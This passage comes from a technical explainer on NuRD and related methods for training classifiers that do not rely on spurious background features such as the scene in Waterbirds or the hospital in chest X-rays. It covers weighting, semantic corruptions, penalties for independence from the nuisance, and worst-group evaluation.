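The weight model must also be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often each label occurs. Neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the true probability of the usual bird is 0.9, but the weight model always gives it 0.99. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the 900 ordinary ones get a weight of 0.505 each, totaling 455, while the 100 exceptions get 50 each, totaling 5,000. Only 8% of the weight now follows the usual pattern, so the classifier would learn to associate water with landbirds. An underconfident model that gives 0.8 leaves 69% of the weight on the usual pattern. Puli and colleagues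 suggest averaging several models or using losses designed for calibration.

### What a proxy must capture

The border of an image works as a proxy for the whole background only if the distribution of the rest of the image, given the label and the border, is the same in training and in use. This holds if the border determines the background in the centre, as when one lake fills the whole scene.

Suppose the border captures only part of the background, so that it can be read only as "water" or "land" and the reading is right 90% of the time. In training, with ρ = 0.9, a waterbird whose border reads "land" is on water half the time. If ρ falls to 0.1, it is on water about 1% of the time. The assumption fails because what the centre of the image is likely to show has changed, even though the label and the border reading are the same.

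Weighting by this border would lower the correlation between bird and true background from 0.9 to 0.74, not to 0.5. If the border were right 99% of the time, the correlation would fall to 0.54. A classifier trained on the weighted data could still gain from using background information that the border misses.

For Waterbirds, the narrow border seems to show enough of the background. Puli and colleagues doubled its width and got a test accuracy of 81%, close to the 83% with the original border. This is less certain for X-rays, because a scanner leaves traces throughout the image and the border may not reveal all of them.

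A proxy can also contain part of the object. If wing tips reach into the border, the weight model can use them to recognise the bird. It then gives low weights to birds with typical wings and high weights to birds whose wings look like those of the other class. Training on the weighted data would discourage the classifier from using wings.

*Nuisances via Negativa* bounds the harm from using an imperfect proxy T. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between p(y | T) and p(y | z), and let m be the typical size of 1/p(y | T), both averaged over the nuisance-randomised distribution. The proxy-weighted distribution then differs from the nuisance-randomised one by at most mε in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all pictures and labels. A classifier's accuracy on the two distributions can therefore differ by at most mε/2.

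At ρ = 0.9, m is about 7, so an ε of 0.02 changes the accuracy by at most 7 percentage points. At ρ = 0.99, m is about 71, and the same ε allows a change of up to 71 points, which is too loose a bound to be useful. A stronger correlation therefore requires a more accurate proxy. Developers who have no record of the nuisance cannot measure ε, so they must judge the proxy from what they know about the task.

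### Images and sentences with their meaning destroyed

*Nuisances via Negativa* generalises the border method with semantic corruptions, which make the object unrecognisable but keep as much of the nuisance as possible. If a weight model can still predict the label from the corrupted input, it must be using the nuisance. Developers need to know what makes the object recognisable, but not what the nuisance is.

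The paper tests four corruptions for images:

- **Patch randomisation** cuts the picture into squares and shuffles them. A bird's shape depends on how its parts fit together, whereas water still looks like water after shuffling.
- **Region-of-interest masking** blacks out a central square, where the object usually is. Using the border as the nuisance is one case of this.
- **Frequency filtering** removes the gradual changes in brightness across an image and keeps the fine detail. On a chest X-ray the heart is a smooth area, so the filter removes most of it.
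- **Intensity filtering** sets the brightest pixels to zero, which also removes the heart.

To check that shuffling makes the bird unrecognizable, Puli, Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on Waterbirds images in which the type of bird was independent of the background. Accuracy was 86% on whole images, 73% on images shuffled in 56-pixel squares and 58% on images shuffled in 14-pixel squares, which is not far above chance. When the type of bird was correlated with the background, weight models that saw the small shuffled squares still predicted the label correctly at least 85% of the time, so they were relying mostly on the background.

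The next table compares the corruptions with random cropping and random noise, two ordinary alterations that are not designed to hide the object. The NuRD columns give average percentage accuracy over ten runs on test sets that reverse a 90% correlation. NuRD's X-ray task is to detect cardiomegaly, because NuRD did poorly on pneumonia even when given the hospital. The Just Train Twice column gives worst-group accuracy. In Just Train Twice, the first network, whose mistakes are used to identify the exceptions, receives only the altered images.

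| Source of the nuisance | NuRD, Waterbirds | NuRD, cardiomegaly | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded background or hospital | 87.2 | 81.7 | – |
| Patch randomisation | 86.9 | 77.0 | 89.0 |
| Region-of-interest masking | 86.9 | 78.7 | 88.2 |
| Frequency filtering | 83.5 | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| Intensity filtering | 86.9 | 71.0 | 87.0 |
| Random cropping | 73.7 | 59.9 | 75.0 |
| Random noise | 82.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
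| Unaltered images | below 70 | – | 86.5 |
| None (ERM) | 68.0 | 65.3 | 72.0 |

On Waterbirds, NuRD does about as well with three of the corruptions as with a record of the background. On the X-rays, the best corruption recovers about four-fifths of the gain from knowing the hospital. These runs use weighted training without the full method's independence penalty, so the gains come from the weights. The corruption matters too, because a weight model given unaltered images could use the bird as well as the background, and NuRD then scored below 70%.

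Adding noise works surprisingly well on Waterbirds. The background covers many more pixels than the bird, so a network can average out the noise and still recognise water, while the bird becomes harder to recognise.

Intensity filtering is the least reliable of the four corruptions. At the worst two of its four settings, NuRD's accuracy on the X-rays was 62.0% and 57.1%, below ERM's. With the other three corruptions, NuRD beat ERM at every setting.

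The corruptions help Just Train Twice more when the correlation is weaker. In a version of Waterbirds where the background predicted the label only 75% of the time, the method had a worst-group accuracy of 78.6% without corruptions, and the four corruptions raised it to between 83.0% and 85.2%. An ordinary network relies less on such a background, so its mistakes are less useful for identifying the images that break the pattern.

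The same approach works for text. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. It can often guess the answer from nuisances, such as how many words the two sentences share or whether the hypothesis contains "not". N-gram randomisation shuffles runs of n words, so "Jon speaks but Bob does not" can become "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which has the same words but the opposite meaning. Premise masking removes the premise, so only clues in the hypothesis remain.

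Puli, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shared words and phrases. With ordinary training, the model scored 63.6%. They then used two methods that train the main model alongside a second model given only the nuisance. Product of experts adds the two models' losses, while debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that the nuisance model gets right.

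| Source of the nuisance | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known nuisances | 66.3 | 69.3 |
| N-gram randomisation (n = 3) | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Premise masking | 64.5 | 65.2 |

Premise masking helps less because it also destroys the overlap between the sentences, which is the nuisance that HANS tests. The researchers chose n = 3 using 1,000 examples from the HANS training set, so the n-gram scores benefit from some knowledge of the test. In a separate experiment where the nuisance was a negation word, shuffling single words raised the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice from 71.3% to 74.3%, and premise masking raised it to 72.1%.

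A corruption fails when it destroys the nuisance or leaves too much of the object. If dogs often appear beside cows, the dog is a nuisance with its own shape, so shuffling hides both animals. A small beak can fit inside a single shuffled square and stay intact. Masking the centre removes any nuisance there. In a digit task where the colours of the background squares depended on their position, shuffling was unsuitable, but masking the centre raised NuRD's accuracy to 71.1%, against 51.7% for ERM.

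### Generating new images or discarding old ones

Instead of weighting the data, developers can generate images with the rare combinations of label and nuisance. In the generative version of NuRD, Puli and colleagues first train a model of p(x | y, z), the distribution of images for a given label and nuisance. They then draw a label and a nuisance value independently from the training data and generate an image to match. For the X-rays, they take a real border and a label and generate the lungs inside the border. The new dataset needs no weights, however strong the original correlation was, but the generator still has to learn what the rare combinations look like.

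This can fail in two ways. First, the generator may largely ignore the nuisance value and rely on the label. For example, it might produce a lake background when the inputs specify a waterbird on land, so the generated images would still have the correlation. Second, the generated images may be of poor quality, which can lead a classifier to learn features that real images do not have.

On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones, perhaps because the generator was trained on only about 3,000 images. On the X-rays, accuracy was 90% on generated images but averaged 41% on the real test set. These generators date from around 2020. Better image quality would ease the second problem, but even a generator that produces perfect photographs could make images that don't depend on the nuisance value.

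Undersampling is simpler: it discards images from the large groups until all groups are the same size. In the example with 1,000 pictures, each rare group has 50, so undersampling keeps 200 pictures. At ρ = 0.99, it keeps only 20. Weighting gives an effective sample nearly twice as large in both cases (360 and about 40).

Undersampling can still produce the more robust network, because it removes the ordinary images that make memorising the exceptions worthwhile. It can't be applied directly when the nuisance is the image's border, since every image would form its own group. Puli and colleagues suggest grouping images by a summary of what the border reveals about the label, such as the weight model's prediction, but they don't test this.

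### Weights in heavily trained networks

The derivation of the weights determines what the average loss should be, but not which network training will find. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the effect had vanished. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, close to the 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point.

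The experiment weights classes rather than combinations of class and background, but Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar failure when weighting groups. Their large networks still had high worst-group error after training on reweighted data.

The cause is the shape of the log loss. For an example that the network already gets right with a large margin m, the weighted loss is approximately

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

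Multiplying the loss by w is therefore the same as subtracting ln w from the margin. In the bird example, an exception has nine times the weight of an ordinary picture, which corresponds to a margin difference of only 2.2. This fixed difference matters less as training enlarges the margins.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that a linear classifier that can separate the classes approaches the same max-margin solution whatever the weights. Convergence is extremely slow, however. Their bound on the remaining distance after t steps is proportional to 1/log t, so the bound at a million steps is still half the bound at a thousand. The weights therefore still affect the result if training stops before convergence. They also have a lasting effect when the classifier cannot fit all the training labels.

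Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation and batch normalisation also preserve some of the effect of the importance weights. L2 regularisation penalises large network weights and so limits the margins. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, but they could not explain why it helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no difference. Undersampling did change the predictions, because it changes which examples the network has to fit. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the importance weights had a strong effect early in training, which then faded.

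Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the problem comes from the loss, not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail of the log loss with one that falls more slowly, like 1/m^α, where m is the margin. With α = 1, an example with nine times the weight needs nine times the margin to reach the same weighted loss, and this ratio stays constant as the margins grow.

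For a simplified linear problem with unequal classes, this loss can provably bring the test error close to zero as the data grow, while the max-margin solution has an error of at least 1/8. The proof uses much larger weights than the usual formula gives, roughly the cube of the ratio between the class sizes. In experiments on CelebA and on an unbalanced set of small photographs, the new loss beat the weighted log loss by up to 9 percentage points.

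NuRD uses the ordinary log loss, but on Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues train the classifier for only five epochs, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and use weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation. Under these conditions, the weights p(y)/p(y | z) should still have an effect. Its size depends on the number of epochs and the strength of the weight decay. The formula doesn't determine either, so developers have to choose them by testing on held-out data.

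## Learning a representation that does not lean on the nuisance

After weighting, a feature that shows only the nuisance no longer helps to predict the label, but a feature that mixes label and nuisance still can. For example, the average brightness of a photograph depends on both the bird's plumage and the scene behind it. If waterbirds tend to be paler than landbirds, brightness still helps to predict the label after weighting, and the background only adds noise. If waterbirds later appear mostly in dark forests, a model that relies on brightness will tend to mistake them for landbirds. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, warns that balancing the data, like ordinary training, can produce a model that does worse than random guessing.

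NuRD's second step, distillation, deals with mixed features by restricting what the network's representation may contain. It is unrelated to the more common kind of distillation, training a small network to copy a larger one.

### Mixed features in the Gaussian example

In the Gaussian example, the nuisance is z = ay + e and the two inputs are

x₁ = y − z + n₁, x₂ = y + z + n₂

Setting a = 0 makes y and z independent, and Puli and colleagues use that member of the family as the randomised distribution. Its best predictor estimates y as (6x₁ + 10x₂)/23, with a variance of 7/23, or about 0.30. Written out, the sum in the brackets is

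6x₁ + 10x₂ = 16y + 4z + 6n₁ + 10n₂

Equal weights on the two inputs would cancel z. But x₂ is less noisy than x₁, so the predictor gives it more weight and tolerates some of z as extra noise. This works only while z is unrelated to y. For other values of a, the term 4z contains 4ay, which shifts the estimate by an amount that grows with a. The predictor's average log loss, minus that of ignoring the input and always answering N(0, 1), is

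[(7 − 4a)² + 112]/322 − ½ − ½ ln(23/7)

When a is above about 5.6 or below about −2.1, this is positive, which means ignoring the input is better. Puli and colleagues report limits of 5 and −1, but their formula, which treats the noise in x₁ and x₂ as independent, gives 5.6 and −1.6.

The predictor from ordinary training at a = 1 does worse than one that ignores the input when a is above 3.5 or below −0.3. Randomising therefore widens the safe range but leaves it finite.

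The sum x₁ + x₂ contains no z. The best estimate from it is (x₁ + x₂)/3, with a variance of 1/3, and this improves on ignoring the input by ½ ln 3, or about 0.55 nats, at every value of a. At a = 0, the predictor that uses both inputs freely gains 0.59 nats, so dropping z loses only about 0.05 nats. The free predictor is better than the sum when a is between about −0.2 and 3.7. Outside that range the sum is better, and the free predictor's loss grows without limit.

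### Uncorrelating representations and their guarantee

One sign of a mixed feature is that knowing the nuisance would improve a prediction based on that feature. In the Gaussian example, knowing z would let us remove it from both inputs and reduce the variance of the estimate from 0.30 to 0.27. It would not improve an estimate based only on x₁ + x₂.

Puli and colleagues turn this test into a definition. The uncorrelating set contains every representation that makes the nuisance useless for predicting the label under the randomised distribution:

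R(p⊥) = { r : y ⊥ z | r(x) under p⊥ }

The sign ⊥ means that the variables on either side of it are independent, and the bar means "given". The set does not depend on how common each nuisance value is in the randomised distribution, as long as every value can occur.

The spread of z does affect a predictor that uses mixed features. Weighting data from a = 1 keeps the training data's wider spread, with a variance of 1.5 instead of 0.5. The resulting predictor relies less on z. It does at least as well as a predictor that ignores the input when a is between −4.3 and 11.8, and worse outside that range. The sum x₁ + x₂ is uncorrelating in both cases.

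Predictions from an uncorrelating representation are, on average, at least as good as predictions that ignore the input, for test data from any member of the family. The proof has four steps, in which r stands for r(x).

1. Because r is uncorrelating, adding the nuisance changes nothing: p⊥(y | r) = p⊥(y | r, z).
2. By Bayes' rule, this equals p(y) p(r | y, z) / m(r | z), where m(r | z) = Σ_y p(y) p(r | y, z) is the distribution of r for a given nuisance value, averaged over the labels.
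3. On a member D, the average advantage over answering with the label frequencies p(y) is therefore the average of log[p(r | y, z) / m(r | z)].
4. All members share the same p(r | y, z). Averaging over r first, with y and z fixed, turns the expression into a KL divergence.

The result is

Perf_D(p⊥(y | r)) = Perf_D(p(y)) + E_D KL[ p(r | y, z) ‖ m(r | z) ]

Perf_D is the score introduced earlier, the negative average KL divergence from the true label probabilities. E_D averages over the labels and nuisances in D. A KL divergence is never negative, so the predictor scores at least as well as predicting the label frequencies would, within every combination of label and nuisance, including waterbirds on land.

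Step 1 fails for a mixed feature. The probability p⊥(y | r) then averages over the backgrounds that appear with r in the randomised data, and different backgrounds may appear with r when the classifier is used.

The guarantee covers log loss but not accuracy. Suppose 40% of waterbirds on water have visible webbed feet, 40% of landbirds on land have visible claws, and the pictures contain no other clue to the bird. A representation that records the background and these clues is uncorrelating, because it includes the nuisance. When a bird on water has no visible feet, the randomised probability that it is a waterbird is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, so the classifier answers "landbird". If it is used on birds that are nearly all on their usual backgrounds, it is right only about 40% of the time. Its average log loss is still about 0.59 nats, better than the 0.69 from ignoring the picture, because it gives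 the true label a probability of 1 when it is right and 0.375 in nearly all the cases where it is wrong.

### The most informative uncorrelating representation

The uncorrelating set can contain many representations, including useless ones such as a constant. Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues identifies the best. It calls a member r* of the set maximally blocking if, given r* and the nuisance, no other member adds anything about the label:

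y ⊥ r(x) | z, r*(x) under p⊥, for every r in R(p⊥)

If such an r* exists, then:

1. It is the best choice on every member of the family at once. For every D and every r in R(p⊥), Perf_D(r*) ≥ Perf_D(r).
2. It carries the most information about the label in the randomised data. For every r in R(p⊥), I⊥(y; r*) ≥ I⊥(y; r).
3. Any other uncorrelating representation with the same amount of information is equally good everywhere. If r′ is in R(p⊥) and I⊥(y; r′) = I⊥(y; r*), then Perf_D(r′) = Perf_D(r*) for every D.

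The proof compares the probabilities that r* and another member r give to the true label:

log [p⊥(y | r*) / p⊥(y | r)]
= log [p⊥(y | r*, z) / p⊥(y | r, z)]
= log [p⊥(y | r*, r, z) / p⊥(y | r, z)]
= log [p(r* | y, z, r) / p⊥(r* | z, r)]

The first equality holds because both representations are uncorrelating, the second because r* blocks r, and the third by Bayes' rule. Averaging the last line over r* gives a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the first part holds. On the randomised distribution, the same average equals I⊥(y; r*) − I⊥(y; r), which proves the second part. If r′ has as much information about y as r*, that difference is zero, so r′ also blocks r*. Neither can then outperform the other, which proves the third part.

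The third part makes the theorem usable. Developers cannot compare representations on test distributions they have never seen, but they can look for the uncorrelating representation that has the most information about the label in the randomised dataset. This representation need not describe the whole object. Puli and colleagues point out that the number of legs is as good as a cut-out of the whole animal for telling cows from penguins, because the rest of the body adds no further information about the label.

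The theorem doesn't prove that a maximally blocking representation exists, and in the Gaussian example x₁ + x₂ isn't one. The difference x₂ − x₁ = 2z + n₂ − n₁ is also uncorrelating, because it contains no information about y. Someone who knew z could use the difference to estimate the noise in x₁ + x₂, so the sum does not block the difference. The sum is still the best linear choice, because the only linear uncorrelating representations are multiples of the sum and multiples of the difference, and the difference alone cannot predict y.

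### Pictures that reveal the nuisance

If the nuisance z can be computed from the input x, it adds no information to x, so y ⊥ z | x holds and the full input is uncorrelating. The full input is also maximally blocking, since no function of x can add information to x. The best predictor is therefore p⊥(y | x), which weighted training estimates. In theory, developers can stop after the first step of NuRD.

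In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli and colleagues use this. A shuffled or masked image depends only on the original image and on random choices unrelated to the label, so they left the penalty out of the runs described earlier. They warn, however, that weighted training can still overfit.

The full input can also be uncorrelating when it doesn't reveal the nuisance exactly. In another Gaussian example from Puli and colleagues, the first input is y plus noise and the second is z plus noise. Under the randomised distribution, the second input doesn't help predict y, so the best predictor uses only the first. This predictor does better than ignoring the input by ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, on every member. Ordinary training at a = 1 gives a predictor that uses both inputs equally and does worse than ignoring the input once a falls below about −0.07.

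Puli and colleagues also give a worst-case result, which they call minimax optimality, for this kind of family. Suppose that the full input is uncorrelating, and that the best predictor for each member with dependent label and nuisance does worse on some other member than a predictor that ignores the input. The randomised predictor never does worse than ignoring the input, so its highest log loss across the family is lower than that of any of those best predictors. Puli and colleagues state the result for the KL divergence from each member's true label probabilities, but their argument establishes it only for log loss. The two measures can rank predictors' worst cases differently because some members are harder to predict than others.

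In Puli and colleagues' own image experiments, every nuisance is a function of the image: its border for Waterbirds and the X-rays, and its most intense pixel for Coloured-MNIST. In theory, this makes the penalty unnecessary, although it might still help a network trained on a few thousand images, where weights can lose their effect. The reported runs use penalty strengths of 1 and 5 but not 0, so the scores do not show how much the penalty helps beyond the weights.

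In theory, the penalty is needed when a nuisance affects the input but cannot be determined exactly from it, as in the first Gaussian example. For instance, a patient's age might change how an X-ray looks, even if the image is not enough to determine the exact age.

### From the theorem to a training objective

Under Theorem 1, the representation to learn is the one with the most information about the label among those in the uncorrelating set. The first part, maximising the information, is ordinary training on randomised data. The mutual information I⊥(y; r) equals the fixed entropy of the label plus the average log probability that the best predictor gives to the true label, so raising that log probability raises the information.

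For the second half, Puli and colleagues first consider subtracting a penalty that is zero exactly when the representation is uncorrelating:

maximise over θ and γ: E⊥ log p_θ(y | r_γ(x)) − λ I⊥(y; z | r_γ(x))

The settings γ belong to the network that computes the representation, and the settings θ belong to the part that turns it into label probabilities. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Training with this objective can get stuck at a representation that contains only the background. Such a representation is uncorrelating, because the background carries no information about the bird in the randomised data, so it incurs no penalty even though it is useless. To improve, training has to add some information about the bird, but a representation that contains a little of both is a mixed feature, which is penalised.

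In the Gaussian example, training can get stuck at a poor representation. Puli and colleagues plot the objective for linear representations at λ = 20. It is highest at multiples of x₁ + x₂ but has lower peaks at multiples of x₂ − x₁, which contains only z and noise. Suppose training has reached x₂ − x₁ and adds a small multiple δ of x₁ + x₂. With a = 0, the information about the label and the mutual information in the penalty each rise by about δ²/2 nats, so the step lowers the objective at any λ above 1.

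Starting with a small λ and raising it gradually could help, but developers would then have to choose a schedule. Puli and colleagues instead require the representation to be independent of the nuisance too, r(x) ⊥ z. Together with the uncorrelating condition, this is equivalent to joint independence, which means that the pair (y, r(x)) is independent of z. The objective becomes

maximise over θ and γ: E⊥ log p_θ(y | r_γ(x)) − λ I⊥([y, r_γ(x)]; z)

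The new penalty splits into two parts:

I⊥([y, r]; z) = I⊥(r; z) + I⊥(y; z | r)

The first part measures how much information the representation contains about the nuisance, and the second is the old penalty. In the Gaussian example, x₂ − x₁ now has a penalty of 0.35λ nats, while x₁ + x₂ still has none. Starting from x₂ − x₁, training can steadily shift weight from x₂ to x₁ until the representation reaches −(x₁ + x₂), and the objective increases throughout.

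Because y and z are independent in the randomised data, the penalty also equals I⊥(r; z | y), the information r carries about the nuisance among pictures with the same label. When Zhang and Ranganath use NuRD for detection, they rely on r being independent of z both overall and within each label.

Joint independence also gives a stronger guarantee. A jointly independent representation has the same distribution for a given label whatever the background, so p(r | y, z) = p(r | y). The advantage over ignoring the input then becomes the same number for every member D:

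Perf_D(p⊥(y | r)) = Perf_D(p(y)) + I⊥(r; y)

Maximising information on the randomised data therefore finds the jointly independent representation that is best on the whole family, even if no maximally blocking representation exists. Its accuracy is also the same on every member of the family, so the failure in the webbed-feet example cannot occur.

### Estimating the penalty with a critic

The penalty depends on how probable each combination of label, representation and nuisance is. When the nuisance is an image border with thousands of pixels, there are too many combinations to estimate these probabilities by counting. Puli and colleagues instead train a second model, the critic, and calculate the penalty from its outputs.

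The critic sees two kinds of triple. Real triples (y, r(x), z) come from one picture each. In shuffled triples, the label and representation come from one picture and the nuisance from another picked at random. The critic estimates the probability c that a triple is real. If both kinds are equally common, the ideal critic's odds are

c / (1 − c) = p⊥(y, r, z) / [p⊥(y, r) p⊥(z)]

The mutual information in the penalty is exactly the average logarithm of the right-hand side over real triples. A real triple with c = 0.8 has odds of 4 and contributes a term of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to that average, while one with c = 0.5 contributes zero. If the pair (y, r) is independent of z, real and shuffled triples have the same distribution, and the ideal critic outputs 0.5 for all of them.

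The critic needs the label as well as the representation. In the earlier example, where r shows only whether two coin tosses match, a critic given only r and z would detect no dependence between them, even though r and y together determine z exactly.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the critic. If the critic is too weak or has had too little training, it gives values near 0.5 even when the representation contains the background, so the penalty has little effect. A critic that memorises its training triples produces a large penalty even when there is no real dependence.

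Training therefore uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains the critic with the representation fixed, and the outer loop then updates the representation and the predictor with the critic fixed. After each outer step the critic is slightly out of date, so the inner loop runs again.

For Waterbirds, the critic includes its own pretrained ResNet-18, which summarises the image border. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units combines that summary with the label and the representation. The critic takes 16 steps for every classifier step, so most of the computation goes into the critic.

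### The full procedure

The version of NuRD that uses weights works as follows:

1. Estimate the label frequencies p(y), and compute a weight wᵢ = p(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ | zᵢ) for each training image with the cross-fitted weight model.
2. Initialise the representation network r_γ, the predictor p_θ and the critic.
3. Draw a batch of images and form their real triples. Make a second set by replacing each nuisance with one from a random training image. These random draws need no weights, because weighting leaves the overall mix of nuisances unchanged.
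4. Update the critic to separate the two sets, multiplying the loss for each triple by the weight of the image that supplied its label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for one or two epochs' worth of batches.
6. Draw a new batch and update γ and θ once to increase the average of wᵢ [log p_θ(yᵢ | r_γ(xᵢ)) − λ log(cᵢ/(1 − cᵢ))], where cᵢ is the critic's output for the real triple.
7. If the critic tends to overfit, reset it to its initial state. Puli and colleagues do this after every classifier update for Waterbirds and the X-rays, but not for Coloured-MNIST.
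8. Return to step 3 until training ends, and keep the model with the best value of the objective on held-out randomised data.

The finished classifier is p_θ(y | r_γ(x)), without the critic.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Puli and colleagues use λ = 1 in all their main experiments. At any finite λ, a little dependence on the nuisance can improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. The table shows how much dependence remains in the Gaussian example. It gives the linear representation that maximises the joint-independence objective on the randomised distribution with a = 0, and the values of a at which its predictor does worse than one that ignores the input.

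| λ | Best representation | Gain over ignoring the input at a = 0 (nats) | Ignoring the input is better when a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3x₁ + 5x₂ | 0.59 | below −2.1 or above 5.6 |
| 1 | about 3x₁ + 4x₂ | 0.59 | below −3.7 or above 10 |
| 5 | about 9x₁ + 10x₂ | 0.57 | below −10 or above 28 |
| No limit | x₁ + x₂ | 0.55 | never |

Raising λ does little harm here and greatly widens the safe range. With real networks, however, a large λ can make training unstable because it penalizes even small dependences, including those that come from errors in the critic. Training may then produce a representation that predicts nothing.

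Puli and colleagues saw this when they tried λ = 5 on Waterbirds and on a two-class version of the Gaussian task. With a few random seeds, the model's accuracy was close to 50% or its penalty remained large. After they excluded the runs with a high validation loss, accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 76%, lower than the 83% at λ = 1. On the two-class Gaussian task it averaged 61%, higher than the 58% at λ = 1. The best linear uncorrelating representation can reach at most 62% on that task.

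They advise choosing the largest λ at which training is still stable across random seeds and the validation loss stays clearly lower than that of a model that ignores the input. By this rule, λ = 5 was too high for both tasks. They suggest that raising λ gradually during training might allow higher values, but don't test this.

### What joint independence gives up

Some useful representations are uncorrelating but not jointly independent of the nuisance. Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues proves that this can matter. Writing R_J for the set of jointly independent representations, they construct a family in which

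max over R_J of Perf_D(r) ≤ max over R(p⊥) of Perf_D(r)

for every member D, with a strict inequality for at least one.

In their example, the label is a fair coin toss and the nuisance z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input shows whether z is negative and includes a clue b, which is either 0 or 1. When z is negative, b matches the label 90% of the time; otherwise b is a coin toss. Negative z is like clear weather, other values are like thick fog, and b is like the outline of the bird.

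The full input is uncorrelating, because it shows whether there is fog and nothing else about z helps predict the label. In clear weather, the best predictor gives the label 1 a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the outline. In fog, it gives 0.5. It is right 70% of the time when half the pictures are foggy. Puli and colleagues prove that any representation that predicts as well as the full input must contain these probabilities. Because the probabilities reveal the weather, no such representation can be independent of z.

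In this example, a jointly independent representation loses all information about the bird. It has to be equally informative about the bird in fog and in clear weather, and a picture taken in fog contains no information about the bird. The representation therefore can't contain any in clear weather either, and its accuracy is 50%.

The same reasoning gives a general limit. For every nuisance value z₀ that can occur, a jointly independent representation satisfies

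I⊥(r; y) ≤ I⊥(x; y | z = z₀)

The representation can therefore be no more informative than the image is under the least favourable nuisance. Counterfactual invariance, a condition behind some alternative methods, implies joint independence and so has the same limit. If one of two hospitals has an old scanner that hides most signs of pneumonia, a classifier that fully met the condition would have to do as badly on the other hospital's sharp images as on the old scanner's blurred ones. A moderate λ lets the classifier keep some of its advantage on the sharp images.

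## Testing the classifier, and what NuRD achieved

NuRD's guarantees assume an exact penalty and unlimited data. Neither is available in practice, so developers have to measure how much a trained network still relies on the background.

### Accuracy for each pairing of bird and background

Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common. Let A_usual be a classifier's average accuracy on the two usual pairings, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and let A_rare be its average accuracy on the other two. On test data with correlation strength ρ, its accuracy is

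accuracy(ρ) = ρ A_usual + (1 − ρ) A_rare

The table applies this formula to four invented classifiers. All figures are percentages.

| What the classifier uses | A_usual | A_rare | ρ = 0.9, as in training | ρ = 0.5, balanced | ρ = 0.1, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Mostly background | 99 | 50 | 94 | 75 | 55 |
| Bird only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
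| Background, with the rule backwards | 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The classifier that relies mostly on background scores highest on images like the training data but does poorly on the reversed test set. The last two classifiers score the same on the reversed set but differently on the balanced set. This difference matters because an overconfident weight model can produce a classifier with a backwards rule. Developers who know the accuracy on all four combinations of label and background can calculate the score at any ρ.

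Average accuracy can hide failures in small groups. On ISIC 2020, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the baseline classifier in *SpurCon* (2026) had an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Fewer than 2% of the images show melanoma, so a classifier that labeled every lesion benign would have about the same average accuracy. Giving the small groups more weight raised worst-group accuracy to 58.6% but lowered average accuracy to about 75%.

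Accuracy estimates for each group are unreliable when the group has few images. NuRD's Waterbirds test set has 800 images, and only 10% of them show a bird on its usual background. That leaves about 40 images each for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. An accuracy of 90% measured on 40 images has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

### Choosing settings on weighted held-out data

Developers normally choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings by accuracy on held-out training data. When that data contains a spurious correlation, this method picks the wrong model. On Coloured-MNIST, for example, a network that classifies by colour gets 90% accuracy on the held-out data, while one that classifies by the digit's shape gets 75%.

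NuRD also applies its weights to the held-out images, so the weighted accuracy estimates the accuracy in the balanced column of the table above. With the weights, the classifier that relies mostly on the background scores 75% and the one that uses the bird scores 90%, which reverses their ranking.

Results in *Nuisances via Negativa* suggest that this works. Puli and colleagues tested four corruptions on both Waterbirds and cardiomegaly. In each of these eight cases, they chose among four settings using weighted held-out accuracy, averaged over ten seeds. The chosen setting also had the highest accuracy on the reversed test set in seven cases, and in the eighth its accuracy was 0.3 points below the best.

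Weighting makes the estimate noisier. The Waterbirds validation set has 756 images, but weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 270 at ρ = 0.9. A weighted accuracy of 85% then has a standard error of about 2 points, so a small difference between two settings is weak evidence that one is better.

Any flaw in the proxy for the nuisance also affects the weighted score. In the earlier example, where the border shows the true background 90% of the time, weighting lowers the correlation only to 0.74, so a classifier that uses only the background would still score 74% on the weighted validation data.

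On benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on shifted data as well, which has given some researchers the impression that ordinary validation is good enough. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that this pattern often comes from pooling different kinds of test example. The paper uses a gradient-based search, OODSelect, to find coherent subsets of the test data in which the pattern breaks down.

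### Probing the representation for the nuisance

A probe is a separate model that developers train to predict the nuisance from the classifier's representation. They should test it on balanced data. If 90% of the birds are on their usual background, a probe can guess the background correctly 90% of the time from a representation that contains information only about the bird.

The probe should also receive the label, for the same reason that NuRD's critic does. A probe's failure does not prove independence, since a stronger probe might succeed.

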